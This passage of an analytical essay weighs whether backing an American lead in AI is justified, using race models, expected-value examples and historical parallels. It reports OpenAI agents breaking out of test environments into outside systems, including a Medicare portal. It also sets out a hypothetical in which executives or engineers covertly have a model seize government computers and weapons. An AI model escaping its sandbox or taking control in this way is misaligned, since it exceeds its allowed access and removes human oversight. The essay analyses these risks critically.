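### Whether concern for foreigners lasts

Foreign aid is a good test of a state's concern for foreigners because most of the people it helps can't vote for the government that pays for it. American aid passed this test when its main programme against HIV, which George W. Bush started in 2003, survived three changes of president. But in 2025 the second Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, the country's main aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes.

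In The Lancet that summer, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected that the cuts could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including about 4.5 million children under five. They compared death rates in countries that had received different amounts of American aid, and estimated what would happen without most of the money. The projection could be much too high if the comparison overstated the aid's benefits, or if other donors and governments replaced a lot of the funding, but even a tenth of it would be 1.4 million deaths.

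The aid cuts are strong evidence against the claim that American concern for foreigners persists through a change of government. Elections, courts and a free press didn't stop the government from withdrawing help that millions of people depended on, as we might expect of institutions that answer to citizens rather than foreigners. Being able to change governments is still a real advantage, because a later government can restore the aid, though too late for anyone who has died in the meantime.

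Foreign opinion of the United States has also risen and fallen with each president. Approval of American leadership was 49 percent in 2009 under Barack Obama, and 30 percent in the first and last years of Donald Trump's first term, according to Ray and colleagues. Approval of China has mostly stayed in the low 30s. But Xi has led China since 2013, so its present policies haven't yet faced a change of leader, and its steadier ratings may not mean it is more dependable. Much of China's best-known spending abroad, on its Belt and Road programme, consists of construction and investment contracts from which it expects a return. Such spending may help the recipients a great deal without showing what China would do for people who had nothing to offer it.

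Hong Kong is the closest thing to a comparable test. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China's leaders promised that the territory would keep its freedoms and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after 1997. Later leaders jailed many people who demanded the rights they believed the treaty gave them, and in 2020 imposed a national security law that ended most organised opposition. The party regards Hong Kong as a domestic matter, so this doesn't directly test concern for foreigners, but it shows that a promise by one set of Chinese leaders may not bind the next, even in a treaty.

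Neither state has been persistently benevolent. The United States abruptly stopped helping people it had helped for decades, and China tightened its control over people it had promised to leave fairly free. The American failure probably did more harm in the short run, but the Chinese one may be a better guide to what would happen under a decisive strategic advantage, because it concerns how a government treats people who can't get away from it.

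### A coalition of democracies

Many people who favour an American lead want the United States to lead with its allies. Anthropic, for example, calls for a lead held by "the US and its allies". This changes the comparison, because other democracies are much better liked than the United States. For nine years in a row, Germany has had the highest approval of the four powers Gallup asks about. A 2026 Lowy Institute poll in Australia, a close American ally, found that 89 percent of people trusted Japan to act responsibly in the world, compared with 31 percent for the United States and roughly a quarter for China.

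A coalition would also be less vulnerable to one bad election. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance, independent of the others, of getting a government that would abuse the lead, and the coalition decides by majority vote. The chance that such governments control the coalition is 22 percent with three members and 16 percent with five. But similar political movements often win in several democracies at about the same time, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

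Votes in a coalition also matter only if its strongest member has to respect them. The United States owns far more computing power than its allies and could ignore them unless they controlled something it needed, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that its chips depend on. Without that leverage, the coalition's lead would in effect be an American lead.

A coalition of rich democracies might not treat the rest of the world well either. Its members could agree to keep most of the benefits for themselves. Germany, Japan and the European Union may be rated well partly because none of them has had the chance to dominate anyone with AI. People who trust the EU to write rules for AI might trust it less if it were years ahead in building the technology.

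A coalition whose members could restrain one another would probably be better than either the United States or China alone. It would be better still if it admitted poorer democracies such as India and Kenya, and treated its lead as a step towards shared control. Someone who finds this convincing has less reason to support measures that only strengthen the United States, and more reason to support measures that give its allies a say.

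### How confident a supporter can be

Suppose a supporter thinks the most important issue has a 40 percent chance of being which state can correct its mistakes, a 40 percent chance of being which state would stop a dangerous AI, and a 20 percent chance of being which state cares more about foreigners. They give the United States an 80 percent chance of being better on the first, 55 percent on the second and 50 percent on the third. They should then be 64 percent confident that an American lead would be better for everyone, and the expected benefit of that lead is only 28 percent of what it would be if they were certain.

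These numbers are rough guesses, but it is hard to adjust them enough to justify great confidence. A supporter who became certain that the United States was better at correcting mistakes and at stopping dangerous AI, but stayed at 50 percent on concern for foreigners, would still reach a total of only 90 percent. Nobody has evidence that strong on either point. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings to promote the idea that America must win, so Americans who feel sure of it should check how much of their confidence comes from people with money at stake.

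The comparison also depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is modest, a state's recent conduct towards other countries is a fairly good guide to how it would use that lead, and the American record since 2025 is poor. If the lead is decisive, it matters more whether anyone could correct the leader's mistakes. The United States has the advantage there, though the evidence for this is weaker.

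Given what we know in late 2026, it seems reasonable to be about 60 to 70 percent confident that an American lead would be better for people everywhere than a Chinese one. Ninety percent would be very hard to defend. A well-informed person in Jakarta or Nairobi could put the figure slightly below 50 percent without making an obvious mistake, by giving more weight to how each country has recently treated outsiders.

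## Weighing a better leader against a more dangerous race

Even if an American lead in AI would be better for everyone, helping to bring it about could do harm. If helping one side makes both sides hurry, it may raise the risk of a catastrophe, such as a large nuclear war or a superintelligent AI that nobody can control. After such a catastrophe, it would hardly matter who had been ahead. Premise 5 of the argument, that backing the better state makes its lead more likely without doing unacceptable harm, depends mostly on how much that backing raises the risk of catastrophe.

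### How much extra risk is worth taking

Backing the most benevolent state is worthwhile only if the gain from making a good leader more likely exceeds the loss from any added risk of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe is worth 0 to the world, state A's lead is worth 80 and state B's lead is worth 50. The risk of catastrophe starts at 10 percent, and if there is no catastrophe, A has a 60 percent chance of leading. Backing A raises that chance to 70 percent.

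Without backing, the expected value is 0.9 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50), or 61.2. With backing, it is (1 − r) × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50), or 71 × (1 − r), where r is the new risk of catastrophe. So backing raises the expected value only if the risk stays below about 13.8 percent. This limit changes a lot with the value of B's lead and the supporter's confidence that A is the better state.

| Value of B's lead | Confidence that A is better | Backing pays if risk stays below |
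|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 20.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 13.8% |
| 70 | 100% | 11.2% |
| 50 | 70% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 60% | 10.8% |

In the last two rows, the supporter may be wrong about which state is more benevolent, in which case A's lead is worth 50 and B's is worth 80. These rows matter most in practice, because the evidence on the United States and China justifies at most about 60 to 70 percent confidence. At that level, a supporter with these values should accept less than two extra percentage points of risk for a ten-point increase in the chance that A leads.

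People who think B's lead would be nearly as bad as extinction can accept far more risk, as the first row shows. This probably explains much of the disagreement about racing. Two people who agree on how dangerous a race would be may still disagree about whether to race, because one expects the rival to impose a permanent tyranny and the other expects a somewhat worse version of ordinary life.

No single engineer can raise a country's chance of leading by ten points, but an engineer's effect on the risk is also tiny, so the ratio between the two effects is what matters. Anyone who dismisses their effect on the risk as too small to count should dismiss their effect on who leads for the same reason. For small changes in this example, someone who is certain that A is better should accept up to about 0.4 points of added risk for each point added to A's chance of leading. That limit falls to 0.16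 points at 70 percent confidence and 0.08 points at 60 percent.

Backing the better state, A, can also reduce the risk of catastrophe if A is more careful than B. Suppose the risk is 8 percent when A leads and 13 percent when B does. Raising A's chance of leading from 60 to 70 percent then lowers the overall risk from 10 to 9.5 percent, so backing A increases the overall risk only if the haste it causes adds more than half a percentage point. This is the most favourable case for premise 5, but it requires A to remain more careful than B while racing.

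### Enmity and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why competitors neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

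Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ with a safety level of s. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it doesn't, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up's expected payoff is s × (1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. Above that level, the runner-up does better by undercutting the leader, so Δ/e, capped at 1, is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

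With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. More enmity means less caution because a runner-up that dreads losing will accept a greater risk of disaster to avoid it, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

The impartial supporter in the earlier example has an enmity of 0.375 toward B, since B's lead is worth 50/80 as much as A's. If the supporter is 60 percent confident that A is better, their enmity falls to about 0.09. A government that regards defeat as being as bad as extinction has an enmity of 1. So an impartial person who supports that government and also adopts its attitude toward defeat will favour far too much risk by their own standards.

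The model gives every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the runner-up's. If China is behind, the United States can be more cautious when Chinese leaders don't dread an American victory. American benevolence would help here only if Chinese leaders believed in it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities, like their safety levels, range from 0 to 1.

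| What the teams know | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In the model, if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level of caution, which is complete safety at an enmity of 0.5. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. This doesn't mean that governments should hide their capabilities from each other, because the model leaves out agreements, which states can't verify without some transparency.

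Backing a state can change both the gap and the enmity, and the leader becomes safer only if the gap grows proportionally more than the enmity does. Suppose, with invented figures, that export controls widen the gap from 0.3 to 0.36 but also raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.8. The gap grows by a fifth and enmity by a third, so the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The same risk applies to any measure that a rival sees as an attempt to hold it back.

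The relevant gap in the model is between the top two teams, whatever their countries. In 2026 the closest competitor of a leading American laboratory is usually another American laboratory, and widening the American lead over China does not ease that competition. A wider lead could help if the American companies merged their projects or agreed on limits, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams.

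The model is far too simple for estimating the actual risk. It gives each team one choice, leaves out war, and assumes that teams know how much danger each precaution removes. The last assumption is optimistic, because a company that underestimates the danger would take even less care than the model predicts.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

People who favour racing usually expect superintelligent AI to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments to understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make racing self-defeating. To benefit from racing, a state would have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI, and then prevent whoever commanded the AI from taking over the state.

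The race could lead to war, because a rational rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of this only in three situations. In the first, China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, which would give the United States much less reason to race. In the second, the project stays secret, which would be very hard given its size. In the third, China holds back because it expects to win, which would make the race so close that nobody had time for safety. Good security also gives a rival more reason to attack the project, because the rival can't steal the technology.

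In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues count starting a war among the risks of a race, along with losing the race and losing control of AI, but they are less sure about a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over computer research. But they think a government might take the chance if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win. Their doubts are reasonable, though the first gets weaker each month. Donald Trump has announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which gives Chinese officials less reason to think Washington regards advanced AI as science fiction.

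Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of AI is more likely in the situation that would make racing worthwhile, though they don't estimate how likely. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. But a sudden leap also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. This argument is convincing, although a state could gain an important lead in cyberattack or surveillance without such a leap. Both the benefit and the danger of that kind of lead are smaller.

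The risk to the winner's own institutions matters especially to someone who supports a state because it is benevolent. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might no longer have to answer to courts and voters at home. Katzke and Futerman add that a race requires speed and secrecy, which make public oversight difficult. In the earlier example, suppose that winning by racing lowers the value of A's lead from 80 to 65. The expected value with backing is then 60.5 × (1 − r). Even if backing removed every risk of catastrophe, making r zero, this would be below the 61.2 expected without backing, so backing would be a mistake.

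*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven things an American national project would have to do: stay ahead, keep AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, build AI that doesn't escape control, turn its advantage into a decisive one, and avoid an authoritarian power grab at home. If each had a 90 percent chance of going well, independently of the others, all seven would go well only 48 percent of the time. Failing at one wouldn't always be a catastrophe, since a project that hit technical limits might do little harm.

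Barnett and Scher rate such a national project as a high risk for loss of control, war and harmful political lock-in, and a low risk for misuse. These ratings are their own judgments, and they already favoured an international halt. They also rate the present arrangement, in which private companies race under light regulation, as a high risk for loss of control and misuse. So someone who opposes a national project because of their ratings has reason to worry about the present arrangement too.

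### Pausing when the rival might not

Many people who accept these dangers still think a race is unavoidable, because each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman reply that states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite poor verification could be good enough.

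That result depends heavily on how good mutual restraint is. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would hold back only if it saw more than a 50 percent chance that its rival was doing the same. And a government that was sure it could control superintelligence might value winning alone above mutual restraint, and then trusting its rival would not be enough to stop it from racing.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of human extinction, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the state. A state that considers these outcomes equally bad will race, accepting the 10 percent risk. An impartial person can't treat extinction and domination as equal, because people would still exist under the rival's power, and some might live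 fairly well. During the Second World War, when scientists considered whether an atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton likewise thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

The May 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* goes further by letting one state be ahead of the other. Each state either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. The pause is temporary, so a state that pauses can still win. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a rough figure from surveys of AI researchers. The states' choices depend on the size of the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, and the cost of losing control.

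The paper describes four "worlds" that depend on these quantities. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because catastrophe would be so bad. In Preemption, both race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to catch up.

If a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −C, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched states with little technical uncertainty both race when C is below about 1.6 and both pause when it is above about 8.9. In between, they need to trust each other in order to pause. So a state can prefer a moratorium without caring about humanity in general, but it has to think losing control would be considerably worse than losing the race.

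Subversion is the most interesting world for someone supporting the leading state. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states race. In the model, pausing while its rival races lowers that chance to 62 percent, but it also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to under 6 percent, because the winner can cause a catastrophe only if it raced.

We can combine this with the invented values of 80 for the better state's lead and 50 for its rival's. The expected value is 65.0 if both race and 65.8 if the better state pauses alone. At 60 percent confidence about which state is better, these figures become 57.2 and 62.2. On these numbers, an impartial supporter should want the leading state to pause, even though pausing would cut its chance of winning by more than a quarter. The result would change if pausing shrank the leader's lead much more, or if the risk from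 racing were much lower than 15 percent.

The paper has limitations. It assumes that governments make one choice and can't respond later, and that each acts as a single person would, without elections or quarrelling companies. It also leaves out the option of continuing more slowly with more attention to safety, though it suggests that this might be rational in a narrow range of circumstances. Its evidence on whether governments are approaching the point where they would prefer a moratorium is mainly expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes. These show that concern has grown, but they are weak evidence of what a government would do when it had something to lose.

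### Spending a lead on safety

The best reply to all this is that a large lead lets a state be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety if necessary. His claim is partly consistent with the race model, in which a wider gap lets the leader take more precautions. On this view, backing the better state could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

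Amodei proposed a three-step version of this in September 2026. AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He argues that extra time is far more useful now than in 2023, because researchers can study dangerous behaviour that earlier models were too weak to show.

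The year or two of safety research that Amodei hopes for is longer than an American lead of six to nine months. In Forethought's October analysis, Parrack suggests that the United States could get around this by limiting the computing power that laboratories use for research while still deploying AI at full scale. Parrack assumes that slowing down would be good for safety, and asks whether the United States is in a position to do it.

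Parrack's calculation starts from the American advantage over China of about nine to one in computing power. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running AI systems (8.5 units to China's 0.5). It could also do twice as much research as China, slowly extending its lead, and use the rest of its computing power for safety and security.

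Parrack adds that pacing may not slow development overall, because haste causes setbacks. A developer that slows down may well finish sooner by avoiding them. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents broke out of test environments and got into outside systems, including an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and the company notified more than 100 organisations of the agents' misbehaviour.

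This makes pacing look much more feasible than a comparison of the best models would suggest. But the country's advantage in computing power is split among companies that do research separately. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one, so if China combined the computing power of four such Chinese laboratories, it would have slightly more than any one American company. Parrack raises this as an objection, along with the possibility that export controls fail. Export controls are also a provocative form of support, so relying on them to create room to slow down may increase the hostility that makes slowing down difficult.

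Slowing down at home might shrink the US lead over China less than it seems, since some of China's capability comes from American models. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists this as a reason for domestic pacing.

Others think the lead is too short however carefully the United States uses it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the same group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so it probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This plan also uses a lead for safety, but trying to stay ahead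 is the fallback.

### Whether leaders actually slow down

A lead makes AI safer only if the leading state uses it for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always does, because it has no other use for the lead. Real leaders have many other uses for a lead, such as selling better products, gaining military advantages, or trying to get further ahead.

There is some evidence that companies will slow down. OpenAI paused training and canceled a release, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's November proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, voluntary action by Anthropic, and interest in pacing from OpenAI. But OpenAI's pauses followed failures, and stopping to deal with a failure is easier than giving up progress when all seems well. The only step in Amodei's September plan that Anthropic committed to take alone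 was admitting evaluators, which makes it easier to check whether a company has slowed down but doesn't slow it down.

In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said that without very strong evidence of danger, both countries would have good economic and military reasons to keep going. A company also has the problem that its American competitors can overtake it long before a Chinese one does. Amodei thinks some of the coordination needed to prevent this would require government support.

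The American government has shown little interest in providing it. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground as a reason not to regulate AI, and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The administration was willing to give up some of the American advantage by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, but it did so for trade rather than safety. The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent, because it continued at full speed after Germany's defeat.

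A supporter should multiply the safety benefit of a lead by the chance that the leading state will use it for safety. Suppose that using the lead this way would halve a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and there is a 30 percent chance that the state will do it. The expected reduction is 1.5 percentage points. If the haste and hostility involved in winning the lead add two points, the overall risk rises by half a point. A supporter with these estimates could do more good by trying to raise the 30 percent chance, for example by working for laws that require companies to slow down together, than by making the lead larger.

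Some kinds of help avoid most of this problem. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control even with rivals, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such research can reduce the risk whichever state leads, so its value doesn't depend on correctly identifying the more benevolent one. It may still affect the race, because an AI that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful.

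## Whether the argument also justifies empires, dictators and coups

An argument proves too much if its reasoning would equally support a conclusion we know to be false or unacceptable. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because the greatest conceivable being would be less great if it existed only in the mind. A monk called Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a greatest conceivable island exists. If the two arguments really take the same steps and there is no such island, at least one step must be wrong, and Gaunilo didn't have to identify which.

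Critics can make a similar objection to backing the most benevolent state, because people have often said that they should rule others for everyone's good. For the objection to succeed, the critic needs a parallel case that satisfies every premise of the argument and has a conclusion we should reject. The argument doesn't support a case that resembles it loosely but fails one of the premises.

Premise 7, that no moral constraint forbids backing the most benevolent state, complicates this test. A supporter can always answer that a coup is wrong and therefore fails premise 7, but that answer is empty unless they can say what constraint forbids the coup and why it doesn't also forbid backing the state. A fairer test is whether a parallel case satisfies the first six premises. If it does, the whole argument depends on the supporter's account of the constraint.

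### Colonial rule for the good of the ruled

Mill rejected the good despot, but in the same book he defended despotism over peoples he considered less advanced. He thought such rule was as legitimate as any other if it did the most to help them improve. He argued that a good despot was a rare accident under native rule, but that a more civilised country ought to be able to supply one constantly. He called rulers who did not even aim at this "selfish usurpers".

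He also wrote that Britain was the power that "best understands liberty" and that it treated foreigners more conscientiously than any other great nation did. He used this to defend Britain's loose ties with self-governing colonies such as Canada, which added to Britain's influence and kept the colonies from being absorbed by a more despotic rival. The case for an American lead in AI is very similar.

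On Mill's own beliefs, British rule in India satisfies the first six premises. The good of Indians is the proper purpose of their government, and who governs them matters enormously. Some rulers are much better than others, and Britain is recognisably the best available. Its rule has brought steady improvement. Independence isn't a realistic alternative, because the stronger nations are bringing all such peoples under their control anyway. (Mill gave weight to Indians' interests but almost none to their own judgment of those interests, and equal concern for interests doesn't obviously rule that out.)

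Mill then gives excellent reasons to doubt some of this. He says the English public knows so little about India that it can't tell good administration from bad, and that it usually makes things worse when it intervenes. Many English people wanted government schools to offer optional Bible lessons, which seemed fair to them, but Indian parents would have assumed that the state was trying to convert their children. English settlers, who often treated Indians with contempt, had friends and newspapers at home to take their side. Even deposed tyrants could find advocates in Parliament, but most Indians could not. Mill concludes that being answerable to the governed is the best safeguard of good government, while being answerable to someone else is as likely to do harm as good.

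Mill's remedy was to leave India to a body of trained specialists, as Britain had done under the East India Company. He thought the company had no duty except to the people it governed and little left to gain from governing them badly. He had worked for the company for 35 years. He was probably sincere, but it is suspicious that he judged his former employer the best available ruler of India.

Later critics judged British rule by its results. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian who sat in the British Parliament in the 1890s, argued in *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901) that Britain was draining India's wealth, partly through the salaries and pensions of British officials. The economist Amartya Sen has pointed out that famines continued until the end of British rule. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed roughly three million people, and India has had nothing comparable since independence. Sen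 attributes this to elections and a free press, which make governments work much harder to prevent famine.

If these critics are right, colonial rule did not satisfy premises 4, 5 and 6, so it isn't a case of true premises leading to a terrible conclusion. But it should still worry supporters of a benevolent state, because Mill believed the premises even though he was well informed, cared about the people being ruled, and listed many of the ways foreign rule goes wrong. Even a valid argument is dangerous if the people who use it tend to believe its premises when they are false.

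### A general and an AI company

Suppose a country's elected government is corrupt, and an honest and capable general could replace it overnight. Who governs matters to everyone in the country, and the general would govern better. But his supporters also have to show that the next election, the courts or a general strike wouldn't solve the problem. And they have to predict how he would behave once nobody could dismiss him, using only his record from when he answered to others. For these reasons, the case for a coup usually fails premises 4 and 6. Someone backing a state's lead in AI has much the same difficulty.

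An AI company is a closer parallel. Its newest model might be far better than any other at hacking, planning and persuasion, and its executives might expect the president to use it to repress people at home and bully them abroad. The law would require them to hand it over, but they could instead have it quietly take control of the government's computers and weapons, and then run the country until they thought it was safe to stop. A faction of a dozen engineers could do the same by secretly training the model to obey them instead of the company.

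The technology is the same, so the stakes are as high as in the contest between states. The executives may think they differ from the president more than the American government differs from the Chinese one. They will probably also feel surer of their own intentions than anyone can be of a foreign government's. They may believe they have no better option, because the president would seize the model as soon as they proposed sharing it. A supporter who thinks 60 to 70 percent confidence is enough to back the United States against China should worry about an executive who is 90 percent confident in the company.

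The harm a failed coup would do rules out many coups, but not all of them. Suppose the company's rule would be worth 70 to the world, the president's control of the model 50, and a failed coup 10. If the executives are certain of these values, the coup raises the expected value when its chance of success is above 67 percent. If they are only 70 percent sure which of the two would rule better, the chance of success has to be above 85 percent. Ordinary plotters rarely have such good odds, but people with a sufficiently powerful AI might.

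The risk of a mistaken seizure of power also grows with the number of groups able to attempt one. If five groups could each seize power, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will try. The groups that judge correctly do nothing, so they can't cancel out the mistake. Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

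### Bertrand Russell and the atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, best known in politics as a campaigner for peace, thought the country should use this monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic weapons, even at the risk of war.

Russell had the idea within days of Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, an article for a Glasgow newspaper, Russell (1945) preferred to put all uranium and atomic bombs under an international authority, but expected both powers to refuse. He described a "less Utopian and less desirable" possibility, in which the United States would force every country except its close allies to disarm. This might take one or two wars, but he thought they would be short. He feared that the United States had too much respect for international justice to do this.

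By October Russell was proposing a confederation that the Soviet Union would have to join. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds in that proposal four conditions for a justified war: peaceful persuasion has failed, the war can be won without exhausting the winners, the world government is democratic, and its purpose is to make later wars less likely. Russell repeated the idea in London in December 1947. According to N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, a newspaper report of the speech, he wanted an alliance that would coerce the "recalcitrant minority", by war if necessary. He added that Russia would probably give way.

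By the following spring, Russell was much less hopeful in private. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, a letter to an American psychiatrist, Russell (1948) reported that military strategists had told him atomic bombs could not stop the Soviet army from reaching the English Channel. He thought that most educated people in Western Europe would be sent to labour camps and die there, and that every big town in England would be destroyed. He still wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." He preferred to wait a few years until the West could defend its position in Germany and Italy, but he did not expect the Russians to yield without war.

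Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell publicly proposed only a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins thinks Russell did advocate a form of preventive war from 1945 to 1947, but expected the threat to work and the war never to happen. Lackey had argued earlier, in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (1984), that a demand to give up national sovereignty is so extreme that the condition hardly matters. Blitz and Perkins are right that Russell's public statements were conditional. But Russell told the BBC in 1959 that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called, so anyone who took his advice had to be ready for an atomic war.

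Russell's later accounts are inconsistent. In 1951 he admitted having hoped that threats would work. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". He withdrew this denial in a 1959 letter, reproduced in The Spectator's *Philosophic doubt* (1970), saying he had completely forgotten his earlier view and had "no excuse to offer". Perkins doubts that he had forgotten it, because Russell referred readers to the 1951 admission in his 1953 denial. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from his letter to Marseille.

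Russell eventually defended the advice as "no disgrace" in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*. He said critics ignored the Cold War evils it might have prevented, but his main defence was that he had thought Russia very likely to yield. That was true of his earlier speeches but not of the letter. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least 12 occasions on which Russell made the proposal, and reports that he also called it "the worst thing" he ever said.

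Russell satisfied several of the premises better than most people who support a state today. He was British and wanted the United States to have the power, so he wasn't simply favouring his own country. By the mid-1960s he had decided that the United States was the main obstacle to peace and turned against it, as an impartial supporter should when the evidence changes. His judgment that Stalin's government would use supremacy worse than Truman's would was also very reasonable.

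His mistakes were mostly about how much harm the policy would do and what the alternatives were. As Lackey reconstructs it, the argument was that a small, one-sided atomic war now would be less bad than an enormous two-sided war later. But the United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and at most 50 in 1948. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, not one American bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey concludes that a war in 1948 would have massacred Russian civilians and left the Soviet army in control of continental Western Europe.

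We can see how much this matters with some invented numbers. Suppose the later war would do 100 units of harm, a war now would do 20, and Russia has a 70 percent chance of yielding to a threat. The threat's expected harm is 6 units, so it is worth making if it lowers the chance of the later war by more than 6 percentage points. If a war now would really do 60 units of harm and Russia has only a 30 percent chance of yielding, the expected harm is 42 units.

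The size of the American stockpile was secret, so Russell could not have known it. People who back a state's lead in AI are often in the same position, because the most capable systems and the plans for using them may be secret too. But Russell knew by May 1948 that the strategists expected Western Europe to fall. In November he still told students that, according to people who knew, atomic bombs would defeat Russia very quickly.

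He also gave too little weight to coexistence. In an April 1948 article he ranked a division of the world into two spheres as the best outcome but thought it unlikely. The world did divide in roughly this way. The American diplomat George Kennan had already proposed patient containment, and had warned that public threats could make it impossible for the Soviet government to back down. Blitz finds no sign that Russell engaged with Kennan's proposal. The world's survival doesn't show that Russell exaggerated the danger, since there were close calls, including the Cuban missile crisis. But his policy would have meant accepting a probable catastrophe in 1948 to avoid a possible one later.

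The writer and former diplomat Nicolson (1947), who was in his London audience that year, asked in *Marginal Comment* who was to decide which nations were good and which were bad. No tribunal could settle the question, and he suspected that the distinction came down to "we" and "they". He took some comfort in thinking that cruelty and untruthfulness are wrong everywhere, so the comparison has meaning even without a judge.

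### Accepting the parallels

Some consequentialists will say that a coup or an empire is justified whenever the premises really hold. This conclusion is not always hard to accept. In April 1974, Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than 40 years, and the country held free elections a year later. Few people think the officers were wrong to act. If the critic's parallel depends on its conclusion being unacceptable, it fails in this case.

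But the Portuguese officers replaced a dictatorship and let the voters choose what came next. Someone who accepts all the parallels must also approve of overthrowing an elected government and ruling without elections if that would be better for everyone. They would have to tell the AI company's executives that the plan is fine if the executives are right about themselves, which the executives already believe they are. If this view became common in AI laboratories, governments would have good reason to treat them as threats and take them over early.

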